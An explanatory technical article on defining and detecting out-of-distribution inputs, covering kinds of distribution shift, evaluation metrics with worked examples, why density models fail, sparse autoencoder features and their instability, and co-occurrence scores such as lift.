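# Out-of-distribution inputs: how to define them by the features of the training data, and how to detect them

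## What it means for an input to be out-of-distribution

In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data a model learned from, and in-distribution when it is consistent with those data. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that tells cats from dogs has only two possible answers. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, it may well answer "dog" with 98% confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) explains that this can happen if the aeroplane shares some of the properties that separate dogs from cats, even though it looks like neither animal. OOD detection aims to identify such inputs before anyone acts on the model's answer.

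A system that detects out-of-distribution inputs can decline to answer or ask a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier that receives selfies from its users and a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene absent from its training. The flagged inputs are also worth keeping because they show which data to collect next.

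Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but the subject is young in deep learning. Li and colleagues trace it to 2016, when Amodei and colleagues called for methods that hold up when the data change, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the classifier's own confidence as a simple baseline for detecting OOD inputs. The field now has several definitions of its problem, but in 2018 Shafaei, Schmidt and Little complained in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that it had no standard one.

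### How a classifier reaches its answer

The training data are the examples from which the classifier learns, here photographs with the label "cat" or "dog". A neural network passes each photograph through layer after layer of arithmetic. The last layer before the output holds a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, and this list is the embedding. From the embedding the network computes one number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a class *k* with logit *z*ₖ:

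*p*(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the aeroplane gets a logit of 1 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", the probability of "dog" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or about 98%. Logits of −6 and −2 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" always add up to 100%, which leaves none for "neither".

A feature is a property that an input can have, lack or have to some degree. People name some features, such as fur, wings or a beach in the background. A network learns others that have no names and are spread across the numbers of the embedding; many papers call the embedding itself "the features". Training on cats and dogs favours features that separate cats from dogs, such as ear shape. Wings don't help with this, so the network may not represent them at all, even though they would show that an image of an aeroplane is out-of-distribution.

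Developers normally estimate how well a classifier will perform by testing it on examples they held back from training. Applying that estimate to later use assumes that all the examples, old and new, are independent draws from the same probability distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that, under this assumption and with enough training examples, a model's average error on the sample is close to its average error over the whole distribution, so a model with low error on the sample should also have low error on new examples from that distribution.

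Inputs can differ from the training data for several reasons. Someone who compiles a set of handwritten characters may throw out the illegible ones, but real writers still produce them. A model that predicts electricity demand from past usage and weather becomes inaccurate once the climate changes or renewable energy spreads. A model can also encounter classes that nobody included in the training set, such as aeroplanes.

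### Why a single input is hard to judge

The usual definition compares two distributions. *Explanation Shift* (2023), for instance, calls a new data set out-of-distribution if the distribution behind it differs from the one behind the training inputs. This works for a batch of inputs. Suppose half of the training photographs show cats and half show dogs, but 90 of 100 new photographs show cats. A simple statistical test would show that the new batch almost certainly came from a different distribution, even though every photograph in it may show an ordinary cat or dog.

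A single photograph has no distribution. Many different distributions could have produced it, and a broad training distribution, such as all the photographs on the public web, could have produced almost any image.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat OOD detection as a hypothesis test on a single input *x*. The null hypothesis is that *x* came from the training distribution *P*, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution *Q*. The test computes one number from *x* and rejects the null hypothesis when that number falls in a chosen range. They prove that, under a mild condition, every such test does no better than guessing against some alternatives, even if it uses exact knowledge of *P*. They do this by choosing a *Q* whose inputs differ from those of *P* but produce the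 same distribution of test numbers.

Suppose *P* produces four images with probability 1/4 each, and the test scores an image by the logarithm of its probability under *P*. Suppose *Q* always produces the first of these images. *Q* is a different distribution, but its images all score log 1/4, as the images from *P* do, so no threshold can separate the two. The definition is at fault rather than the test, because it depends on where an input came from, while the person running the classifier wants to know whether the input resembles the training data. The first image resembles that data as closely as any image could.

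Zhang and colleagues add a second limit. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If the supports of *P* and *Q* overlap, so that *Q* sometimes produces inputs that *P* could also have produced, every test must sometimes err. They doubt that this explains the failures on standard test sets, because nobody would expect a distribution of animals and vehicles to produce a house number, however many samples they drew. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) accepts the same impossibility in the general case and constructs a learner for a narrower one, in which the in-distribution support is convex (it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members) and does not touch the OOD support. Photographs, taken as raw pixels, do not meet the first condition, because the midpoint between two pictures of cats is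 a double exposure rather than an ordinary photograph of a cat.

One way to define out-of-distribution inputs is to specify the alternative distribution in advance. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses a hidden variable to determine whether each test image comes from the in-distribution or from one particular out-distribution, and the detector has to infer which. This problem is well-posed, but a detector that solves it may be of little use on a third kind of image.

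The other way is to measure familiarity directly, for example by how often the input's features occur, alone and in combination, in the reference distribution. This is the data the input is compared with, usually the training data. No photograph of a cat or dog has wings and a tail fin, so the aeroplane is unfamiliar. The theorem still applies, because the detector won't flag images from a source that has ordinary features in ordinary combinations. The choice of features also determines which departures the detector can detect.

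Some researchers use a third definition for models with very broad training data. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was trained on such a wide range of pictures that few images are unlike its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang et al., 2024) reports that work on CLIP therefore counts an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed. If a user lists cats and dogs, a picture of an aeroplane is OOD no matter how many aeroplanes CLIP was trained on.

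### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes the appearance of the inputs but not their classes. The distribution of inputs, *P*(*X*), differs between training and use, while *P*(*Y*|*X*), the probability of each label *Y* given the input *X*, stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on images of a dog in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", and the classifier can in principle give it.

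Semantic shift introduces a class that is absent from training. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs has no right answer for a fox. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in *P*(*Y*|*X*), while Yang and colleagues define it as a change in *P*(*Y*), the mix of labels. Read literally, the second definition also covers the batch with ninety cats in it, because its mix of labels differs from that of the training data. Yang and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition stated in words, that OOD inputs must not share labels with the training data.

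The fox is also an example of near-OOD, an input that closely resembles the training data, since it has the fur, ears and muzzle. The aeroplane is far-OOD. The difference is one of degree, but it matters when interpreting results, because a detector that catches aeroplanes may still miss foxes. According to Miyai and colleagues, the common benchmark treats ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as in-distribution and other collections as OOD, and the two differ so much in meaning that telling them apart may be easy. Newer benchmarks divide ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown ones.

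Yang and colleagues think a detector should usually not flag the dog in the raincoat. They describe semantic shift as the mainstream target because people want a classifier to recognise a dog in any clothing. Their rule is to detect inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", which allows exceptions. A hospital may want a classifier of medical images to refuse anything that departs from its training data, and a game-playing agent may be useless outside the game it learned. Li and colleagues also point to a practical conflict. Engineers design networks so that the output stays the same under harmless changes, such as an object moving across the picture, which makes the output a poor signal that something changed.

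Researchers still disagree about what "OOD" covers. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some reserve the term for new classes, while others also include changes of style, context or domain. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that this may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data and ask researchers to state which shifts their work covers.

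### Anomalies and open sets

Anomaly detection looks for inputs that stand out from the rest. Li and colleagues separate it from OOD detection because an anomaly may just be a rare member of the training distribution. For example, if two of the thousand cats in the training set are hairless, a hairless cat is unusual, but the distribution has not shifted. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) instead calls the rare member an outlier and keeps "anomaly" for a sample from another distribution, such as a zebra among horses.

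Whatever we call it, the hairless cat is a persistent problem for detectors, because any familiarity score based on rarity will be low for it, and may be lower than the score for a fox.

In open-set recognition, a classifier must sort the known classes accurately and reject inputs from classes absent from its training data. This is nearly the same as OOD detection under semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues regard the two as the same problem with different conventions. Researchers in open-set recognition split one data set, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. Researchers in OOD detection pair two data sets, such as CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) with SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also allow extra training data, which open-set researchers discourage. The conventions have since converged. Miyai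 and colleagues found no open-set papers built on vision-language models at the leading venues by June 2024, and they consider the field absorbed into the harder OOD benchmarks.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score *s*(*x*) is a single number for each input, higher for more familiar ones. The detector accepts *x* if *s*(*x*) is at or above the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. Suppose that a detector for the classifier of cats and dogs gives ten test inputs these scores:

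| Input | In-distribution or OOD | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel on a lawn | in-distribution | 0.95 |
| Tabby on a sofa | in-distribution | 0.90 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.85 |
| Terrier on a lead | in-distribution | 0.80 |
| Two kittens | in-distribution | 0.70 |
| Rabbit | OOD | 0.50 |
| Hairless cat | in-distribution | 0.40 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.30 |
| Bus | OOD | 0.20 |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.10 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD one. Five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The spaniel and the tabby each score higher than all five OOD inputs, the terrier and the kittens each score higher than all but the fox, and the hairless cat scores higher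 than three. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. Accepting four of the five in-distribution inputs here would give only 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, which lowers the threshold to the hairless cat's score of 0.40. At that threshold, the detector also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, the fox and the rabbit, so the FPR95 is 40%.

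A single low score can affect AUROC and FPR95 differently. If the hairless cat had scored 0.05, AUROC would fall to 72%, but FPR95 would jump to 100%, because a threshold low enough to admit the cat would also admit every OOD input. Papers also differ on which inputs they call "positive". Yang and colleagues use the term for in-distribution inputs, while Zhang and colleagues use it for OOD inputs. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes what FPR95 measures. Under Zhang and colleagues' convention, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs, which is 60% for the ten inputs in the table.

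## Choosing the reference data and the features

Measuring how familiar an input is requires first choosing the data to compare it with and the features to compare. These choices can change whether the input counts as out-of-distribution.

### Which data to compare with

A small classifier has one training set, so there is little choice of reference data. A language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), usually learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a very large mix of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Once a company deploys the model, the requests it receives may not match either dataset.

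Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, mention a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Suppose an airline has fine-tuned a model on booking conversations only, and wants it to help customers with anything that concerns their flight. Four prompts then compare with the three possible references as follows:

| Prompt | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Requests the airline wants to serve |
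|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me a flight to Oslo on Friday" | familiar | familiar | in scope |
| "My flight is cancelled, can I get a meal voucher?" | familiar | new | in scope |
| "Write a sonnet about autumn" | familiar | new | out of scope |
| A booking in the airline's private codes | new | familiar | in scope |

The voucher request is ordinary web text but unlike anything in the booking conversations. If it were flagged, the airline would learn that its fine-tuning data have a gap. Flagging the sonnet would stop the assistant from doing a task outside its intended role. The pretraining data are the least useful reference for either purpose because, as with CLIP, nearly every input resembles something in them.

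Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use the requests that an agent should handle as the reference. An agent here is a language model assigned to a particular task, and a detector has to decide whether a request is within the agent's scope or whether the system should reject it or send it elsewhere. They treat this as OOD detection by assuming that in-scope requests follow a distribution that the scope induces. But a scope such as "anything about the customer's flight" is a rule that determines which requests belong, not how often each kind arrives. In practice, they learn the reference from a sample of in-scope texts, with no labelled OOD examples and no further training of the language model.

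That sample can misrepresent the scope. In one test, Shaheen and Mendelson treated news articles labelled "Business" as in scope and articles labelled "Sci/Tech" as out of scope. Most of the Sci/Tech articles that their detector accepted most confidently were about earnings and markets, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. When they reversed the roles, the detector accepted Business articles about software releases and a wireless network upgrade. If the scope is business news, the Intel article is in scope and its label is wrong.

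### Why probability density cannot replace the choice of features

Fitting a density model to the raw inputs and flagging those with low density does not reliably remove the need to choose features. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this method can fail even if the model is perfect.

For a continuous quantity, density is probability per unit of length, so it depends on the scale. If an invertible function replaces *x* by *u*, the density changes by the factor by which the function stretches or squeezes the line at that point:

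*p*(*u*) = *p*(*x*) / |d*u*/d*x*|

In a standard normal distribution, each value *x* has a cumulative probability *u*, the chance of drawing *x* or less. Measuring the density in *u* instead of *x* divides it by the slope of the cumulative probability. That slope equals the density at *x*, so every point has density 1 in *u*.

| *x* | Density of *x* | *u* | Density of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 | 1 |
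| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99997 | 1 |

The change loses no information, because we can recover *x* from *u*. But a detector that flags low densities would flag *x* = 4 on the original scale, and on the new scale it could not distinguish *x* = 4 from *x* = 0.

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. Suppose we want each point *x* to have density *s*(*x*), where *s* is continuous and stays above some positive number. We choose a new coordinate *v* whose slope at *x* is *p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*). Dividing the original density *p*(*x*) by this slope gives the new density, *s*(*x*). If the data has many dimensions, changing one coordinate is enough.

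Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the usual coordinates, which nobody chose in order to fool a detector, are arbitrary, because manufacturers tune film and image sensors for particular purposes and the people who compile data sets shrink the images. Their proof assumes that the density is positive everywhere, but where it is exactly zero, it stays zero in all coordinates. Zhang and colleagues rely on this when they assume that a distribution of animals and vehicles never produces a house number. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of that assumption, since the slightest Gaussian noise on the images would make the density positive everywhere. Low density alone therefore doesn't prove that an input is strange, although their result doesn't mean that density in pixel space always fails.

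### Counting discrete features

The probability of an event does not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. For example, if *x* is a standard normal variable and *u* is its cumulative probability, then *x* > 3 and *u* > 0.99865 are the same event, with probability 0.00135. The presence of a binary feature is also an event, so its frequency does not change with the coordinates, though someone still has to decide how to separate one feature from another.

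Le Lan and Dinh give an example of how much the choice of features matters. In their generated image, about 99.9% of the pixels are nearly black, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 10. About 0.1% are white, and 0.01% are a dark grey just above the black range. The black pixels spread over a thousand times the volume of colour space that the white ones occupy, so black and white have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones.

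Whether white pixels count as rare depends on the categories. With just "white" and "dark", white pixels are one in a thousand and stand out. If each unit cube of colour space is its own category, the white cube is as common as each dark one, so it doesn't stand out.

Text has the same problem, and Le Lan and Dinh list the division into tokens, and even the choice of language, among the arbitrary decisions that change a probability. If a program counts "colour" and "color" as different words, British spelling will look unusual in an American collection. They still see partitions as a sound way to bring in prior knowledge, because whoever draws a partition has to do so deliberately. The definition of "unlike the training data" then depends on the features.

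### Which features of a text should count

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which do not. In film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features and "movie" is a background feature. Book reviews use much the same words of praise, but with "book" in place of "movie". Arora and colleagues call this change background shift, which is close to covariate shift.

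They assume that the semantic features φₛ and the background features φ_b are independent, and that the background features are independent of the label *y*. It follows that

*p*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*(φₛ|*y*) *p*(*y*)

In this idealised case, the background features are equally probable under every label, so a classifier's confidence can depend only on the semantic features. An estimate of how probable the whole text is depends on both.

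Arora and colleagues tested this with two detectors. One used the highest class probability from RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier. The other used the average probability that GPT-2, a small text generator, gave to each token after fine-tuning on the in-distribution texts. The AUROCs for five of their pairs were:

| In-distribution | OOD | Shift | Classifier confidence | Text probability |
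|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four classes of Wikipedia article | Ten other classes | semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| Long film reviews | Reviews of businesses | background | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| Long film reviews | Film reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | semantic | 63.7% | 53.5% |

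Text probability did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with background shift. But the classifier trained on short film reviews classified 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the held-out film reviews. If background features count, a detector is correct to flag the business reviews, but it rejects inputs that the classifier handles well.

The edited film reviews are harder to categorize. Annotators changed as little as possible, so a typical edited review is still an ordinary film review with ordinary sentiment words, and both detectors did poorly. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that dividing features into two independent groups is a simplification. When they used a larger RoBERTa, confidence separated long film reviews from business reviews better (74.5% instead of 67.1%). They suspect that the larger network represents some of the background features. If so, the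 same score can depend on different features in different models.

*General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2025) presents a method for tables of data, such as patient records. The method first selects the variables that help predict the outcome, then measures how far a record departs from the training data in those variables alone. Lu and Ishwaran argue that a shift in irrelevant variables can make a record look unusual while the model's prediction remains valid. For example, an odd appointment time shouldn't lead a hospital to distrust a survival estimate.

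This works less well when the danger is a new class, because a selection based on cats and dogs would discard the aeroplane's wings.

### Pixels, tokens, named attributes and embeddings

Raw pixels need no interpretation, but their frequencies mean little. Shifting a photograph of a cat sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel value but not what the photograph shows. Counting whole images doesn't help either, because almost every new photograph has a frequency of zero in the training data. Tokens are better features because they are already discrete and often carry meaning, though counting them treats "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated.

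Attributes named by people make a detector's decisions easy to explain. For example, it might flag a photograph because the photograph shows wings. However, someone must list the attributes and label every reference example, and a person who has only cats and dogs in mind may not think to include wings.

Embeddings come with the network, so nobody has to write a list of features. But they are continuous, and Le Lan and Dinh show that their objection to density also applies to learned representations, even one that contains only the information relevant to the task. Counting requires a threshold for each number in the embedding, and a single number rarely stands for a single property. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes this difficulty as polysemanticity, where individual neurons activate in contexts with unrelated meanings.

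### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to rewrite such activations as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit stands for one feature. An SAE receives a vector *h* of activations from one layer of the network. Its encoder multiplies *h* by a matrix *E*, adds a constant vector *b*, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

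*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

The vector *z* is the sparse code, and each of its entries is a latent. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the code:

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations, so *ĥ* is a weighted sum of the directions that belong to the active latents, plus a constant. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce the loss

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

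The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in the code. A TopK SAE drops the second term and instead keeps the *k* largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero.

For example, suppose there are two activations, with values (3, 4), and three latents, with directions (1, 0) for "fur", (0, 1) for "grass" and (0.6, 0.8) for "snow". If the encoder uses the same directions, the latents get the values 3, 4 and 5. A TopK SAE with *k* = 1 keeps only "snow", and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. "Fur" at 3 and "grass" at 4 would also add up to (3, 4), but their total activity would be 7 instead of 5, so the penalty would favour "snow" as well.

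Real SAEs are much larger. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) turned 512 activations into 8,192 latents, of which at most 64 to 256 could be active at once. The latents have no names at first, so a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it.

A feature can count as present when its latent is active, but "active" needs a definition. Shaheen and Mendelson averaged each latent over the tokens of a request, removed latents that are common in all text, and kept the ten strongest in each layer. They then built a detector on those latents.

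Latents may also be too coarse to detect some OOD inputs. Shaheen and Mendelson's detector had an AUROC of only 73.9% at separating 150 specific intents from everything else on CLINC150, a set of requests to assistants. They attribute this to different intents activating overlapping sets of latents. That may be part of the reason, but their comparison method, which uses no latents, also did much worse here (86.6%) than on far-OOD texts (over 99%).

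### Different training runs find different latents

The latents an SAE learns depend on the random values it starts from. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only these starting values. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). They called a latent shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B.

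Some of the latents without a partner were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. They compared only decoder directions and used a different model, so this does not contradict the lower figures. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference:

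| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type reconstructed the activations least accurately. More training improved stability, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

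Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. This matters for OOD detection because a detector based on rarity gives rare features the most weight, so it may rely heavily on latents that another training run would not have found.

The instability has some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same subspace, even though the individual latents differ. In an artificial test, they confined 20 of 100 known features to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A score that combines all the latents in such a subspace might therefore be more stable than one that treats each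 latent separately, although the study compared latents, not how inputs were classified.

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues instead predicted stability from a single run, using six statistics that are quick to compute. Their predictor ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 86.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% for activation frequency alone. Surprisingly, latents with many similar neighbours were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Stability also depended strongly on *k*. About 64% of latents were stable with *k* = 64, 56% with *k* = 128 and 3% with *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, most latents were hardly ever active.

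### Latents that occur in clusters

Even stable latents are not always separate features. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of latents were active on the same token in two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. If two latents are independent, the frequency of the pair is the product of their separate frequencies. Most latents behaved independently, but a small fraction formed clusters whose members were active together more often than independence would imply.

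One cluster contained latents for "some of" and "all of". Both were also active on phrases in between, with the "some of" latent stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger for "almost all of". In another cluster, seven latents each stood for a day of the week, while an eighth was active when the day had no space in front of it. On its own, the eighth looked like a second latent for Tuesday, and its role became clear only when Clarke and colleagues examined it with the others.

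Treating correlated latents as independent can make an ordinary input look unusual. If two latents are each active on 1% of tokens and always occur together, then both are active on 1% of tokens. Multiplying their frequencies gives 0.01%, which makes the pair seem a hundred times rarer than it is.

Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller clusters in SAEs with more latents. But adding latents also has a drawback. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents common to two runs falls as the number of latents grows.

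## Measuring how often features occur and occur together

Once someone has chosen the reference data and the features, the definition comes down to counting. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if an input has feature *i* and 0 if it lacks it. The frequency *p*ᵢ is the share of reference examples that have feature *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the share that have both *i* and *j*. A feature that comes in degrees, such as brightness, also has a value *a*ᵢ. Relative to these data and features, an input is out-of-distribution if it meets at least one of these conditions:

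| Condition | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is rare or unseen | *z*ᵢ = 1, with *p*ᵢ near 0 | Wings, when the training data show cats and dogs |
| A value lies outside the range seen | *a*ᵢ below the minimum or above the maximum in the reference data | A photograph brighter than all the training photographs |
| Familiar features form a rare or unseen combination | *z*ᵢ = *z*ⱼ = 1, with *p*ᵢⱼ far below *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ | A cow on a beach |

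If the two features were independent, they would occur together with frequency *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. Combinations can also involve three or more features. "Near" and "far below" are matters of degree, so a detector needs a threshold.

Maxime Riché's *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, a forum post, gives informal names to the last two conditions. "Extreme information" means feature values in a range never seen during training, and "inner OOD" means an unseen mix of values that are each familiar. Riché guesses that a model given extreme values may behave as it does at the edge of the familiar range, and that a model given an unseen mix may blend its behaviours for the nearest familiar inputs. The post reports no experiments testing these guesses.

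Ecologists have measured how often familiar values occur in unfamiliar combinations. They predict where a species could live from the climate where it is known to live, and the predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar climates. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) studied an Australian shrub and found 10,785 points around the world where every climate variable was within the range of the reference data. At 6,617 of these points (61%), the combination of variables broke the correlations in the reference data, which checking one variable at a time would not have detected. *Present and Future Climatic Suitability of Castilleja tenuiflora in Mexico* gives the same warning about forecasts based on seven climate variables.

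### Surprise when features are independent

The surprise of an input is the negative logarithm of its estimated probability. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the input is half as probable. The simplest estimate treats the features as independent and multiplies one factor for each, *p*ᵢ if the feature is present and 1 − *p*ᵢ if it is absent. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

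*S* = −Σᵢ [*z*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ + (1 − *z*ᵢ) log₂(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Collecting the terms that contain *z*ᵢ gives

*S* = *C* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ log₂((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ), where *C* = −Σᵢ log₂(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The constant *C* is the surprise of an input with no features. Each feature present adds its own fixed amount. A feature found in one example in a thousand adds about 10 bits, one found in half of them adds nothing, and one found in 99.9% of them subtracts about 10 bits. If fur is that common among photographs of cats and dogs, the hairless cat scores about 10 bits more than an otherwise identical cat with fur.

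Many calculations ignore absent features and add −log₂ *p*ᵢ for each present one. For rare features this makes almost no difference (6.64 bits instead of 6.63 at a frequency of 1%), but it leaves out the missing fur. Both versions also give high scores to inputs with many features. A photograph of a crowded street may contain dozens of features, each fairly uncommon, and so score higher than a photograph of a single wing. Dividing by the number of features present corrects for this, but it also reduces the effect of one strange feature among many ordinary ones.

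### A cow on a beach

Independence is the larger problem. Suppose that, of 100,000 reference photographs, 5,000 show a cow, 30,000 show grass and 8,000 show a beach. Cow and grass appear together in 4,000 photographs, cow and beach in only 4. Counting present features only, the two combinations compare as follows:

| | Cow and grass | Cow and beach |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs expected under independence | 1,500 | 400 |
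| Photographs found | 4,000 | 4 |
| Surprise under independence | 6.1 bits | 8.0 bits |
| Surprise from the pair count | 4.6 bits | 14.6 bits |

The 8.0 bits are the sum of about 4.3 for the cow and 3.6 for the beach, rounded after adding. Any other feature found in 5,000 photographs would give the same total on a beach. For example, if parasols were as common as cows and 3,000 photographs showed one on a beach, a parasol on a beach would also score 8.0 bits under independence, but only 5.1 bits from its pair count. Under independence, the cow on the beach scores higher than the cow on grass only because beaches are rarer than grass, so the pair count is needed to detect that the combination is unusual.

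The correction from one row to the other is the logarithm of the lift:

lift = *p*ᵢⱼ / (*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ)

Researchers use lift to find products that shoppers buy together because it controls for how popular each item is, as *An in-depth Analysis of Occasional and Recurring Collaborations in Online Music Co-creation* (2021) explains. A lift of 1 means that two features occur together as often as they would if they were independent. Cow and grass have a lift of 2.7, so seeing them together is 1.4 bits less surprising than it would be under independence. Cow and beach have a lift of 0.01, which makes seeing them together 6.6 bits more surprising.

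A combination can have high total surprise even when its lift is ordinary. Suppose that a saxophone appears in 630 of the photographs and a ladder in another 630, and that the two are unrelated. About 4 photographs will show both, so a saxophone next to a ladder also scores 14.6 bits, but its lift is about 1. Total surprise is therefore the better measure for detecting rare things of any kind, and lift is better for detecting odd combinations.

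With more than two features, correcting for every pair can subtract too much. Suppose three features each occur in 1% of examples and always occur together. Their true joint surprise is 6.6 bits, but treating them as independent gives 19.9 bits. Each of the three pairs has a lift of 100, worth 6.6 bits, so subtracting all three corrections leaves zero, as if every example had these features. Subtracting only two, enough to link the three features in a chain, gives the right answer in this case. Pair counts can also miss a new combination. If one member of a family of three always holds the camera, every pair of relatives is common in their album, but a picture of all three is new.

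### Finding the least expected pair

Another way to avoid adding up corrections is to keep only the largest. *Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) scores a record by its least expected pair of patterns, using the negative logarithm of the lift. In the paper's example, half of a population drinks Coke, half drinks Pepsi and almost nobody drinks both. Someone who drinks both has two common habits, so a method that scores each habit separately would not flag that person.

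The researchers tested this on artificial data with 5,000 records. Two patterns each occurred in about 20% of the records, so they would have occurred together about 200 times if they were independent, but the researchers made them occur together only once. Their score always ranked that record first. OC³, an existing method that looks for records that common patterns describe poorly, ranked it 2,420th on average, near the middle of the list. Because the planted record was exactly the kind the new score is designed to find, the test shows that the calculation works and that OC³ misses such pairs, but not that the pairs matter in practice.

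On real data, the contrast was less sharp. In a census file of 48,842 people, the highest score went to a woman whose relationship was recorded as "husband", and the next three went to men recorded as "wife". OC³ ranked three of these four people in its top 150. In a file of 101 animals, the highest score went to the platypus, the only egg-laying mammal in the file. Among conference abstracts on data mining, the highest-scoring one combined "pattern mining" with "training", which here meant physical exercise. Some of these records may be errors and others true but unusual, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

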